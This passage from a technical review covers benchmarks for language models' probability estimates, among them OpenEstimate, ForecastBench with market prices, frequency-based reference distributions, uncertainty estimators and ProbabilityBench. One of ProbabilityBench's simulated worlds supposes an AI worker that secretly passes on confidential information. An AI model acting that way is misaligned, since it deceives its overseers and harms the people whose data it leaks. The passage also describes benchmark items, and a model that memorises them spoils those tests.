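For detailed profiles, a researcher could compare the outcomes of pairs of people whose profiles match exactly. As with repeated labels, half the rate at which paired outcomes differ estimates the average unavoidable Brier loss. But most of the matched people would have common profiles, so the estimate might not apply to unusual ones.

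Another option is to treat XGBoost's output as p*, which assumes that people with similar facts have similar probabilities. Its ECE was 0.00 to two decimal places, but a calibrated predictor can give the same output to people whose true probabilities differ. Researchers who need exact probabilities for detailed profiles have to simulate the people, as some have done with credit applicants.

### Statistics for random subgroups

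*OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) tests models on estimating averages for groups of people, jobs or companies. It has 178 statistics: 43 from job listings on Glassdoor, 61 from the company-funding database PitchBook and 74 from NHANES, a US health survey. One example is the average weight of US adults who have diabetes and a blood mercury level within a certain range.

The researchers generated most of these statistics with a simple algorithm:

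1. Choose one, two or three conditions at random from values that occur in the dataset.
2. Keep only the rows that meet all of them, and start again if too few remain.
3. Compute the average of the target variable and its standard error.
4. Accept the statistic if its average differs from the average of the full dataset by at least 5% and by more than the standard error.
5. Record the combination of attributes so that the algorithm doesn't use it twice.

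A model may have read the average weight of American adults many times, but it has probably never seen the average for a randomly chosen combination of conditions. It can still make an informed estimate if it knows how weight varies with diabetes and age. Renda and colleagues acknowledge that some leakage may remain. Nineteen of the 178 statistics have no conditions, and publications may well report some of those.

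For each statistic, the model chose a normal, lognormal or beta distribution and gave its parameters. According to the prompt, the distribution should describe uncertainty about the group's average, not the variation between individuals. For example, if a model is unsure whether the average weight is 80 or 90 kilograms, its distribution should cover both values, but it needn't cover 60 just because some people weigh that much.

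To judge accuracy, the researchers compared the centre of the model's distribution with an estimate from a few randomly chosen rows from the relevant group. The table shows how often OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, came closer to the true average than that estimate did.

| Rows available to the baseline | Salaries | Company funding | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37% | 51% | 74% |
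| 10 | 22% | 51% | 60% |
| 20 | 13% | 49% | 47% |
| 30 | 9% | 51% | 38% |

Renda and colleagues conclude that a model's estimate is, on average, about as good as one based on five samples from the data, but the number varies widely. For o4-mini, it was fewer than five for job listings but between 10 and 20 for patients. For company funding, estimates based on samples hardly improved with more rows. A few companies probably raised so much money that a random sample of 30 often gives a poor estimate of the average.

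The estimates were still useful when combined with data. Updating o4-mini's distribution with five real rows gave a better estimate than using the same five rows alone in about 70% of cases in all three domains.

The models' distributions were too narrow. A normal distribution has 80% of its probability within 1.3 standard deviations of its centre. For the best models, it took about two standard deviations to cover 80% of the true salary and health values, and about three for company funding. All the model families also tended to overestimate the true values. A model's narrower distributions tended to have smaller errors on the health questions, but not reliably on the others. Changing the system prompt, the reasoning effort or the way of asking for a distribution made little difference.

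A follow-up study, *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), reports that larger models do better but extra reasoning doesn't always help. It also recalibrates the models' answers with conformal prediction, which uses questions with known answers to set the width of the intervals.

### A known value without a known width

OpenEstimate provides each true average to within a small sampling error, but not the correct width for a model's distribution, because that depends on the information the model has.

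Suppose a group's average cholesterol level is 195. One model answers with a normal distribution with mean 190 and standard deviation 5, and another answers with the same mean and a standard deviation of 20. The narrower distribution assigns 2.5 times as much probability density to the true value, so it gets a better log score on this question. But if the first model's estimates are typically off by 20, its distribution was too narrow and its better score here was luck.

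*OpenEstimate* therefore has to judge widths across many items, as an ordinary calibration test does. If the narrower distributions are calibrated, about 68% of true values should lie within one standard deviation of their centres. *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025), which tests interval estimates of rough quantities, explains that one could always defend a narrow interval on a single question as the model's real belief. Across all its questions, intervals from both frontier and open models contained the true value less often than they should have.

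Each subgroup description determines one average, so p* puts essentially all its probability on a single value. As in SALT, all the uncertainty is epistemic.

Changing the question can make the same data much more informative about probabilities. Suppose 400 of 1,000 surveyed adults in a subgroup have diabetes. The 40% is a fixed statistic, but it is also an estimate of p* for a randomly chosen member of that subgroup, with a standard error of about 0.015. If a model gives such a person a 25% chance of having diabetes, its KL divergence from the estimate is

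0.4 ln(0.4/0.25) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.75) ≈ 0.054 nats.

A researcher can calculate this from one question, so the filtering algorithm could produce probability questions with near-exact answers if enough people remain in each subgroup.

### Events that nobody can look up yet

Forecasting benchmarks use future events, so the answers don't exist when a model responds. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) collects questions every night and releases a new set every two weeks. Its "market" questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. Its "dataset" questions come from records such as stock prices and counts of political violence. One dataset question is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%.

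In the first ForecastBench results, from 2024, superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) clearly outperformed the best language model. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above superforecasters on market questions.

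The superforecasters in this comparison made their predictions in 2024, so the institute has to adjust statistically for the difference in questions. It lists this as a caveat and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes the same objection more forcefully, though the company sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the result.

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Their lead was about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, concludes that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional forecasting questions.

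Equal scores don't show how close either group is to the true probabilities. The institute notes that superforecasters are only a reference point and that AI may exceed them. Without p*, researchers can't say how much room for improvement remains.

Each event happens only once, so each question provides one label. Researchers can ask dataset questions about protests in many countries and months, and past data show how often protests rise by 10%. But a forecaster who reads the news also knows whether Niger has just had a disputed election, and there may be no other month with the same information to estimate the probability from.

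Researchers therefore need many questions to compare good forecasters, and live tournaments provide few. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes a season with 99 questions for both professionals and AI systems. In the earlier example, reliably detecting the difference between forecasts of 0.7 and 0.6 took about 660 questions.

### Market prices as reference probabilities

A prediction market gives a price for each question before the event happens. Traders can buy a contract that pays $1 if the event occurs and nothing otherwise. If the price is 30 cents, a trader who thinks the probability is 40% has an expected profit of 10 cents from buying. Such purchases push the price up, so the price reflects the views of people who risk money on the outcome.

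*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026), a thesis, treats market prices as the best available approximation of the true probabilities. Until a market question resolves, Karger and colleagues score a model by the squared distance between its forecast and the previous day's crowd forecast.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 entries on ForecastBench with the market prices that forecasters could see. After correction for multiple tests, 442 entries did significantly worse than the price and none did significantly better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to showing an advantage.

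But a price isn't p*, partly because it depends on information that the question doesn't contain. ForecastBench shows forecasters a price from ten days before their forecasts are due. On 3,175 resolved questions, that price had a Brier score of 0.084, while the price on the due date scored 0.077 because traders had learned more in those ten days. Neither price gives the probability based on the question's text alone, although a model that can search the news has information more like the traders'.

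Market prices can also be wrong. On the 57 market questions from 2024 that had resolved by August 2026, the superforecasters had a better Brier score (0.083) than the market (0.100). If the prices had been the true probabilities given everything the superforecasters knew, they could not have expected to beat the market. The sample is small and the difference is barely statistically significant, so this is modest evidence that some prices were wrong, and it doesn't show which ones.

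Scoring a model by its distance from the price also rewards copying the price, even when the price is wrong. If the true probability is 0.6 and the price is 0.7, a perfect forecaster gets a squared error of 0.01 and a model that copies the price gets zero. Models can gain a lot by copying. Dominus compared results for ForecastBench's own test models with and without the price in the prompt. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100, the models averaged about 52 without the price and 68 with it. Repeating the price would have scored 71.

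About half of the market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0 or 1. These questions are of little use for testing whether a model can tell a 40% chance from a 60% one, which is where knowing p* would help most.

### Leakage and the cost of waiting

Researchers could avoid waiting for outcomes by asking about events that have already happened but are too recent for a model's training data. Karger and colleagues caution against trusting this approach because developers' stated cut-off dates may be inaccurate and later stages of training can add newer information. Such test sets also go out of date, because each new generation of models is trained on text about more of the events.

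If a model has already read about an event, its score doesn't measure how well it would have forecast that event, and this leakage can make the score better or worse depending on the reference. Suppose the market price was 0.4, the event happened, and a model that had read about it answers 0.95. Its Brier score against the outcome is 0.0025, which is nearly perfect, but its squared error against the old price is 0.30, which is large.

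Web search can also leak answers. *AI forecasting in 2026* discusses a system that scored 0.108 on two rounds of ForecastBench questions that had already resolved, against 0.111 for the median superforecast. Its developers found leaked information in 1.65% of search results. That rate could still matter, because learning the answers to about 3% of average questions would account for the whole 0.003 difference. The developers also tested the system live on 64 markets, which was too few to tell its performance apart from that of the market consensus.

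Live questions remove these doubts but take time to resolve. ForecastBench waits 50 days before adding new systems to its main leaderboard, because early rankings are less stable. Only 57 of the 90 market questions given to the superforecasters in July 2024 had resolved two years later. Dataset questions have horizons of up to ten years, and by the time the longest ones resolve, nobody will be using the models that answered them. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that the resolved questions are mostly short-term, so the current rankings are less informative about long-range forecasting.

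### Choosing between the three designs

| | Census questions (folktexts) | Subgroup averages (OpenEstimate) | Live forecasts (ForecastBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Real people, described by lists of facts | Real quantities, often with odd combinations of conditions | Questions that people already ask and bet on |
| Leakage | Public but anonymous records | Unlikely for random subgroups, possible for overall averages | None if forecasts precede the event |
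| Main cost | Little beyond running the model | Access to data and checking for small groups | Weeks to years of waiting |
| Known about one item | One outcome, or p* if thousands share the facts | The true average, but not the right width | One outcome and sometimes a market price |

Short census descriptions are the best of these options for checking a single stated probability. They have real outcomes and enough matching cases to estimate p* closely, and researchers can produce them in large numbers. But people who use a model to assess a loan or job applicant usually give it much more than an age group and a level of education. Each added fact makes the question more realistic but leaves fewer matching people from whom to estimate p*.

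## Probabilities from answer frequencies in text

For most factual questions, no survey records how often people give each valid answer. For example, Elsa and Anna are both valid answers when the question asks for one princess in the film *Frozen*. Large collections of text do show how often writers mention each name. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) converts such counts into answer probabilities for about 3,000 questions. It then tests whether common measures of a model's uncertainty reveal how far the model's probabilities are from these reference values.

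The two datasets are MAQA* and AmbigQA*. MAQA* has 468 questions from MAQA, an earlier collection of questions with several valid answers. AmbigQA* has 2,553 questions from AmbigQA, a set of real search queries that often have more than one meaning. For example, "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?" could refer to dyslexia or an anagram.

### From counts to probabilities

Tomov and colleagues used an almost fully automatic procedure:

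1. A language model rewrites each question to ask for exactly one answer. "What are the essential components of the fire triangle?" becomes "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?"
2. The same model extracts a keyword from the question, such as the title of a film.
3. A search program finds the passages in English Wikipedia that contain both the keyword and a valid answer. The index has 65 million passages with an average length of about 65 words.
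4. Another language model reads up to 1,000 of these passages per answer and keeps those that state the fact in question.
5. The researchers divide each answer's count by the total for all valid answers.

The fourth step, an entailment check, removes passages that contain the keyword and the answer but don't support that answer to the question. For example, the Alamodome is one valid answer to the question of which stadium the New Orleans Saints used for home games after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. A passage about a Saints game there in 2001 contains the keyword and the answer, but it doesn't show where the team played home games after the hurricane.

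For the *Frozen* question, the researchers counted 188 passages for Elsa and 91 for Anna. The probabilities are 188/279 = 0.67 and 91/279 = 0.33, with an entropy of 0.63 nats. For the fire triangle, the counts were 31 for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen. The probabilities are about 0.35, 0.36 and 0.28, and the entropy is close to the maximum of 1.10 nats for three answers.

This method is much cheaper than collecting 100 human labels per question, but the counts are often small. If passages were independent draws, the standard error of Elsa's share would be 0.03 with the 279 *Frozen* passages, while a question with counts of 3 and 1 would have a standard error of 0.22. The real errors are probably larger because a single long article can supply many passages. The researchers also discarded every question where a valid answer had a count of zero, so the datasets over-represent facts that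 Wikipedia covers well.

### Comparison with other corpora

Developers rarely publish their training data, so Tomov and colleagues used Wikipedia as a stand-in. To check this choice, they repeated the counts on two much larger language model training datasets. In RedPajama, they counted places where the keyword and the answer occur within 100 tokens of each other. In the Pile, they used software that recognises names of people, places and works. They did not check for entailment in either count.

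The average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the Wikipedia and RedPajama probabilities was 0.05 for MAQA* and 0.07 for AmbigQA*. An average of 0.07 is not negligible. With two answers, a divergence of 0.07 nats could mean that one answer has a probability of 0.67 in one corpus and 0.30 in the other. Most questions had much smaller divergences, which the researchers describe as negligible, but a minority with large ones raised the average. The reference probabilities therefore seem stable for most questions but unreliable for some.

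Both larger collections also include Wikipedia text, so the three counts are not fully independent.

### Why entropy works when one answer is certain

Outside such datasets p* is usually unknown, so researchers estimate epistemic uncertainty from the model's behaviour. One common estimator is semantic entropy, which is computed by grouping sampled answers by meaning and taking the entropy of the model's distribution over the groups. High entropy is supposed to indicate that the model lacks knowledge.

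Tomov and colleagues prove that this inference is sound when only one answer is right. In that case, as in SALT, the KL divergence is −ln of the probability the model gives to the right answer.

Suppose there are two possible answers and the model's entropy is at least 0.5 nats. Neither answer can have a probability above about 0.80, because a split of 0.80 and 0.20 has an entropy of 0.50. Whichever answer is right, the KL divergence is at least −ln 0.80 = 0.22 nats. In general,

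KL(p* ‖ p) ≥ −ln α,

where p is the model's distribution and α is the highest probability that any answer can have at that level of entropy. The guarantee is weaker when there are more possible answers. With ten, an entropy of 0.5 nats still allows one answer to have a probability of 0.91, so the minimum error is only 0.09 nats.

Low entropy is less conclusive because a model can be confident and wrong, though a model with a low average loss can't make this mistake often. Suppose a model's average log loss is 0.3 nats, and 80% of its predictions have an entropy of at most 0.2 nats, which requires a top probability of about 0.95 or more. If the top answer is wrong, the right one has a probability of at most 0.05, so the loss is at least 3.0 nats. Losses this large can occur on at most 10% of all questions, or the average would exceed 0.3. This means at most 12.5% of the confident predictions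 are wrong, and the rest have a loss of at most about 0.05 nats.

The usual estimator for an ensemble is mutual information, which is the entropy of the models' average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. It can never exceed the entropy of the average prediction, so if one answer is certain, high mutual information also implies a large error.

### Why entropy fails with several valid answers

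These guarantees no longer hold when the true distribution can be spread over several answers. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.67 to Elsa and 0.33 to Anna. This prediction has an entropy of 0.63 nats, but its error depends on the true distribution.

| True probabilities (Elsa / Anna) | Entropy of the prediction (nats) | KL divergence from the truth (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 / 0.33 | 0.63 | 0 |
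| 1 / 0 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| 0 / 1 | 0.63 | 1.11 |

Tomov and colleagues prove a general version of this, called non-identifiability. For any prediction p, the error is zero if p is the true distribution. If instead the answer with the lowest predicted probability, p_min, has a true probability of 1, the error is −ln p_min. The prediction is the same in both cases, so no function of p, such as its entropy or its highest answer probability, can recover the model's epistemic uncertainty.

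Ensembles have a similar problem. Suppose two of three models always answer "Elsa" and the third always answers "Anna". Their mutual information is 0.64 nats, which suggests a serious lack of knowledge, but their average prediction almost exactly matches the Wikipedia counts.

The proof applies to a single prediction, so it doesn't rule out a useful correlation between entropy and error over many questions. If nearly all questions in a collection have one right answer, entropy will still identify many errors. If nearly all have evenly spread answers, low entropy is instead the sign of a large error. Interpreting entropy therefore requires knowing which kind of question it is, and the model's probabilities alone don't provide this information.

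Methods that use additional information can avoid the limit. Tomov and colleagues suggest modelling uncertainty during training and mention pair prediction and higher-order calibration, both of which use several labels for the same input.

### Testing three families of estimators

Tomov and colleagues tested six models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 14B. They compared three families of estimators:

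- **Variation in the output**, which includes semantic entropy, the probability of the most likely answer, and two other measures.
- **Internal activations**, from which small trained predictors estimated the model's KL divergence before it produced an answer.
- **Ensembles**, in which the researchers computed the mutual information of the three base models or the three instruction-tuned ones.

The questions with one certain answer were 2,000 items from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The score is the probability that, of two questions, the one with the higher estimated uncertainty also has the higher KL divergence from the reference distribution. As with AUROC, 0.5 is chance level. The table shows the range of scores across models and estimators.

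| Family | TriviaQA | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in the output | 0.69–0.91 | 0.49–0.62 | 0.56–0.67 |
| Internal activations | 0.65–0.80 | 0.56–0.65 | 0.56–0.62 |
| Ensembles | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

Ensembles performed consistently well on TriviaQA but no better than chance on MAQA*. One of the output measures, iterative prompting, was designed for questions with several answers. It adds a possible answer to the prompt and checks whether the model's answer changes, on the theory that this is less likely when the model has learned the relevant facts. Iterative prompting scored only 0.53 to 0.60 on MAQA*.

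The theory doesn't cover internal activations, so the evidence against methods that use them comes only from experiments. A better predictor, or one trained on more than a few hundred MAQA* questions, might detect a signal that the tested predictors missed.

Within the ambiguous datasets, scores fell as the entropy of the reference distribution rose. On the most ambiguous questions, many estimators were worse than chance, meaning higher estimated uncertainty tended to go with smaller error. The theory predicts this reversal, and noisy counts can't easily explain it, since random noise would pull scores towards 0.5 but not below it.

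The researchers describe performance as close to random, which fits MAQA* better than AmbigQA*. In another test, they used Gemma 3 12B's semantic entropy to separate questions with an error above ln 1.5 (0.41 nats) from the rest. The AUROC was 0.95 on TriviaQA, 0.54 on MAQA* and 0.78 on AmbigQA*. They attribute the higher figure for AmbigQA* to its many questions with almost no entropy in the reference distribution. Semantic entropy can therefore still be useful on a mixture of clear and ambiguous questions.

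Larger models didn't solve the problem. Across four sizes of Gemma 3, from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, the score for semantic entropy rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA*. Small models often knew none of the valid answers and guessed widely, so their high entropy did indicate ignorance. Larger models knew more of the answers, and more of their entropy came from choosing among them. All of these models are far smaller than the best current ones, but the trend gives no reason to expect entropy to work better in a more knowledgeable model.

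On most questions, instruction tuning made the models give the same answer nearly every time, even when several were valid. The tuned models' entropy was close to zero, and their average KL divergence was higher than the base models'.

The error also depends on the probability assigned to valid answers that a model never gives. The researchers estimated each model's distribution from 30 sampled answers and set this probability to 0.01. A model that always answers "Elsa" therefore gets an error of about 0.89 nats on the *Frozen* question. With a probability of 0.001 instead, the error would be about 1.65 nats.

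Another possible problem is that the paper's formula for a model's distribution weights each sampled answer by its probability, even though likely answers already appear more often in the sample. If a model gave Elsa 0.67 and Anna 0.33 and always worded each answer the same way, the formula would produce about 0.80 and 0.20. A model that matched the counts perfectly would then seem to have an error of 0.05 nats. Neither detail affects the proofs, but both make the measured errors less exact than two decimal places suggest.

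### Fame and correctness

Counting passages measures how much people write about an answer, which may have little to do with how good the answer is. Elsa gets twice Anna's probability, but Anna is arguably the better answer to a question about princesses, because Elsa becomes queen early in the film. The problem is more serious for one of the paper's examples, where a user asks which medication to take for type 2 diabetes. Writers may mention metformin more often than other drugs, but the share of passages that name it is not the probability that it suits a particular patient.

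The reference probability means something narrower, the chance that a passage picked at random from those that state a valid answer states this particular one. In the terms used earlier, the outcome is what a writer wrote.

It's also unclear why a model should reproduce these frequencies. In the fire triangle example, the user asked for only one component, so a model that always answers "heat" is right every time. But its KL divergence from the counts is about 1.9 nats, which would be a very large error in the *Frozen* example. High epistemic uncertainty on MAQA* therefore doesn't mean that the model is likely to give a wrong answer.

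Tomov and colleagues offer two defences. The theoretical one is that an ideal model with unlimited data would reproduce the distribution of its training text and so have no epistemic uncertainty. They conclude that the reference distribution has to come from that text, not from an outside judgment about which answers are best.

This argument is more convincing for base models than for instruction-tuned ones, which developers train to be helpful rather than to imitate text. Even for a base model, the ideal prediction would match how often each answer follows that exact question, not how often passages state the fact in any form. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models approach the co-occurrence distribution as data increase.

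They also defend co-occurrence as the target on empirical grounds. Models perform better on facts that appear often in text, and the KL divergences in this study were smaller for questions with higher counts. This would be expected if co-occurrence is the right target, but it would also happen if models had learned more of the valid answers on well-covered subjects.

Tomov and colleagues also cite *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024) as evidence that models' probabilities correlate with corpus statistics on factual questions. That study found no significant correlation for translation or mathematical word problems, so the defence may not extend beyond factual questions.

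Frequency can also favour wrong answers. In cases where models had chosen a wrong answer, *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) removed the part of their internal state associated with common words. This moved the models towards rarer words but recovered the right answer in at most 5.4% of failures.

### Perturbing the reference probabilities

The researchers also tested whether errors in the counts could explain their results. They averaged the model's error over all the distributions that could plausibly have produced the counts, instead of treating 0.67 and 0.33 as exact. To do this, they used a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to express uncertainty about a set of probabilities. The parameter for an answer with count n was 1 + γn, where a larger γ means more trust in the counts.

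With γ = 1, Gemma 3 12B's score for semantic entropy fell from 0.55 to 0.50 on MAQA* and from 0.66 to 0.56 on AmbigQA*. As γ increased, the scores returned to their original values. Tomov and colleagues take this as support for their findings, because allowing for uncertainty lowered the estimators' scores.

This is weak support, because a vaguer reference is harder for any estimator to match and should lower scores anyway. The test also doesn't show whether errors in the original counts had already reduced the scores. Replacing Wikipedia with another corpus is more informative. On MAQA*, the same score was 0.55 with RedPajama and 0.53 with the Pile, and on AmbigQA* it was 0.65 and 0.60, respectively. The result therefore doesn't depend on using Wikipedia.

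Neither test shows whether frequency is the right target. The non-identifiability proof holds for any true distribution that can include several answers, so it doesn't depend on using frequency. The measured scores do depend on it, and a different target could make them better or worse.

### Predicting errors when any valid answer counts

Users usually care more about whether an answer is right than about its distance from a reference distribution. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Nakov and Panov (2026) measured correctness directly by counting any valid answer as correct, which requires no reference probabilities. Starting from MAQA questions, they wrote three versions of each: one with a single right answer, one that asks for any of several valid answers, and one too vague to answer without clarification. People checked every question, and 539 sets of three remained. Because the three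 versions cover the same subject matter, comparing them is better controlled than comparing TriviaQA with MAQA*.

The researchers tested 16 uncertainty measures on five models, including GPT-4.1. They scored each measure by how much it improved accuracy when they discarded the most uncertain answers first. A score of 0 is no better than discarding answers at random, and 1 is perfect.

On average across the models, all 16 measures did worse on the questions with several valid answers. Semantic entropy fell from 0.589 to 0.429, the best score on those questions, and stated confidence fell from 0.611 to 0.262. Despite these large declines, the scores were still well above chance. Seven of the 16 measures did slightly better on the multi-answer questions for Qwen2.5 14B, however, and four did for Llama 3.1 8B. A smaller test with the reasoning models GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 also showed an overall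 decline.

The decline occurs because a model that divides its probability among several valid answers looks uncertain even though all of them are right, as in the earlier example of renewable energy sources. Standard training encourages this division. As *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Evidence* (2025) explains, a training example that raises the probability of one valid answer lowers the probabilities of the others.

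Vague questions had the opposite effect, with measured uncertainty lower than for ordinary wrong answers. The models almost never asked for clarification, and instead chose one interpretation and answered consistently. Ambiguity can therefore make a model look too uncertain when it lies in the choice of answer, and too confident when it lies in the meaning of the question.

These results are compatible with those of Tomov and colleagues, because the two groups measured different things. A model that always answers "heat" makes no errors in one test but has a large KL divergence from the frequency distribution in the other. On questions with several answers, uncertainty measures lose part of their value for predicting wrong answers and most of their value for estimating the distance from a frequency distribution.

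In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) also found that uncertainty scores tracked errors closely on clear questions but only weakly on ambiguous ones. To correct for this, they trained a classifier to estimate whether a question is ambiguous and used its output to adjust the predicted chance of error. With Qwen3 14B, one version of this method raised the score for semantic entropy from 0.421 to 0.513 on AmbigQA and from 0.641 to 0.759 on TriviaQA, on the same scale as Goloburda and colleagues.

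The improvement on TriviaQA is notable because researchers usually treat its questions as unambiguous. Staliūnaitė and colleagues estimate that about 16% are ambiguous. If that is right, the TriviaQA results of Tomov and colleagues come partly from ambiguous questions, and the contrast with MAQA* might be even larger without them.

It is less clear that the improvement comes from recognising ambiguity. The classifier was not very accurate, with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.73 on AmbigQA and about 0.62 on TriviaQA. Yet its estimates often helped more than the datasets' own ambiguity labels did. With those labels, the same method raised the semantic entropy score on AmbigQA only to 0.471. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a graded estimate is more informative than a yes-or-no label. Another possibility is that the classifier detects general signs of difficulty. With all six uncertainty measures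 combined, the same adjustment raised the AmbigQA score only from 0.555 to 0.571, so the other measures already contained much of the information it provided.

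## Simulated tasks with exactly known probabilities

Probabilities estimated from annotators, population records or text counts all contain some error. If researchers invent the process that produces the outcomes, they can calculate the true probability, p*, exactly. Dai and colleagues did this for ProbabilityBench, a benchmark released in October 2026 with three simulated "worlds". In the credit world, a model reads a short memo about a company and estimates the probability that it will default within a year. In the peer-review world, the memo summarises a manuscript's strengths and weaknesses, and the model estimates the probability of acceptance. In the safety-audit world, the model estimates the probability that an AI worker has secretly passed on confidential information.

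### From hidden factors to a probability

All three worlds follow the same recipe:

1. The researchers list the factors that matter, such as a company's cash buffer, and specify how likely each combination of values is.
2. They write a fixed rule that assigns an outcome to every combination.
3. They decide which factors to show and which to hide.
4. A program draws a combination at random and describes the visible factors in a memo.
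5. To find p*, the program adds up the probabilities of all combinations that would produce the same memo, then calculates what share of this total leads to a positive outcome.

If z is a combination of factors, x is the set of visible facts and Σ runs over all combinations that match x, this is

p*(x) = Σ P(z) for combinations with a positive outcome / Σ P(z) for all combinations.

Statisticians call this summing over hidden values marginalization.

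This invented example is much simpler than the worlds in ProbabilityBench. A company has a cash buffer C of 0, 1 or 2, with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. A random shock changes the buffer by R, which is −1, 0 or 1 with probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The company owes 1 and defaults if C + R is below 1.

| Cash buffer | Probability | Shocks that cause default | Probability of default |
|---|---|---|---|
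| 0 | 0.25 | −1 or 0 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.50 | −1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | none | 0 |

If the memo leaves out the cash buffer, every company looks the same, and p* is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.275. The best guess is always "no default", so the Bayes error is also 0.275. If the memo includes the buffer, p* is 0.9, 0.1 or 0, and the Bayes error falls to 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.075. The remaining errors come from the shock, which the memo never includes.

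Suppose a model answers 0.10 when the buffer is hidden. Its KL divergence from the truth is

0.275 ln(0.275/0.10) + 0.725 ln(0.725/0.90) ≈ 0.12 nats.

The same answer would be exactly right for a memo that showed a buffer of 1.

### A memo from the credit world

The credit world has eight factors with three levels each, plus the company's sector, the state of the economy and a random shock, for a total of 393,660 combinations. One memo describes a healthcare company in a contracting economy, with strong cash generation, little access to refinancing and three customers who provide 80.7% of its revenue. The memo leaves out the cash buffer and the loan principal due soon. The stored probability of default is 0.123.

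Readers can check this figure by hand from the published rules. The visible facts show that the company generates 5.5 units of cash and owes 2 units of debt service. The hidden buffer is 1, 3 or 5 units, the hidden principal is 1, 3 or 6, and the shock ranges from −3 to 3. The company defaults if 5.5 + buffer + shock is less than 2 + principal. Most of the risk comes from combining the smallest buffer (probability 0.45) with the largest principal (0.25), in which case the company avoids default only if the shock is +3. This combination contributes 0.45 × 0.25 × 0.97 = 0.109 to the default probability, and all the others add 0.014.

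Each memo also contains eight facts that don't affect p*, such as the number of employees or charts in the filing. The model has to work out that it should ignore them.

The researchers can make outcomes less predictable by hiding more factors or making shocks more common. The table gives the Bayes error in the credit world.

| Hidden factors | No shocks | Standard shocks | Shocks twice as common |
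|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.026 | 0.052 |
| Cash buffer | 0.099 | 0.108 | 0.115 |
| Cash buffer and principal | 0.158 | 0.167 | 0.176 |

Real data don't allow such control. A bank can delete a column from its loan records, but it can't calculate how much this raises the Bayes error.

### Keeping the probability when facts become text

The calculation gives the probability of default for a list of facts, but a language model reads text. Dai and colleagues prove that p* stays the same under two conditions:

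- **The text adds no information about the outcome.** The program that writes the memo may use only the visible facts. It may also vary the style at random, if the variation has nothing to do with the outcome.
- **The text keeps every visible fact.** A program must be able to read all of them back from the memo.

In the invented example, the wording of the memos can make the stored probabilities wrong. Suppose a language model writes the memos, knows the outcomes, and adds "management is concerned" only for companies that default. The true probability for a memo with this phrase is 1, but the stored value is still 0.275. Or suppose the memos describe buffers of 0 and 1 with the same word, "modest". The stored values are 0.9 and 0.1, but a reader can't tell the two kinds of company apart, so the true probability for both is 0.275/0.75, or about 0.37.

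ProbabilityBench meets both conditions by using a fixed phrase for each value of a factor, with no phrase contained in another. It states the numerical facts in fixed sentences with explicit units.

### Comparing 16 models

p* is the probability that a reader who already knew the rule that produces the outcomes would give. The memos don't explain this rule, so the models have to infer it from examples. Dai and colleagues gave each model 25 memos with their recorded outcomes, then asked for a probability for a new memo. The models never saw a true probability, and in the credit and peer-review worlds the memos omitted one factor. They tested the models on 300 new memos per random seed, with three seeds in each world.

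Even an ideal learner would have a KL divergence above zero after 25 examples. If all the memos looked the same, as in the invented example with the buffer hidden, it could predict the share of defaults among the 25, and its KL divergence would average about 0.02 nats. In the peer-review world, the visible assessments form 6,561 combinations, so the learner would almost never see the same one twice. The score therefore reflects both how well a model guesses the rule and how well it expresses uncertainty.

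The 16 models were eight generative language models and eight decision models. A decision model takes a question with a fixed set of answers and returns a probability for each one, without generating text. TypeSafe AI introduced the first decision model, Jev, in September 2026, and others soon followed.

GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest average KL divergence in peer review, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest in the other two worlds. Both are generative models that list at $2 per million input tokens, while the decision models cost between $0.02 and $0.24. In each world, the researchers also identified the models that no other model beat on both price and accuracy. Decision models accounted for ten of the 14 results across the three worlds. The researchers did not test whether the differences were statistically significant.

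A separate experiment varied the number of examples from 0 to 50 for Jev and GPT-5.6 Luna, a generative model, with 500 memos per seed. In peer review, 50 examples reduced Jev's KL divergence from 0.248 to 0.203 nats but raised Luna's from 0.199 to 0.411.

For comparison, a forecaster who ignores the memo and always gives the overall acceptance rate of 24.1% has a KL divergence of about 0.36 nats, which is the difference between the entropy of the outcome without the memo (0.552) and its average entropy with the memo (0.194). Luna did much better than this forecaster with no examples, presumably because the invented rule resembles real peer review, but did worse than the forecaster with 50. Dai and colleagues do not explain the decline, and Luna's results varied a lot between seeds. Examples helped both models in the credit world, especially Jev. In the safety audit, Jev hardly changed and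 Luna did best with no examples.

### Scores above the possible ceiling

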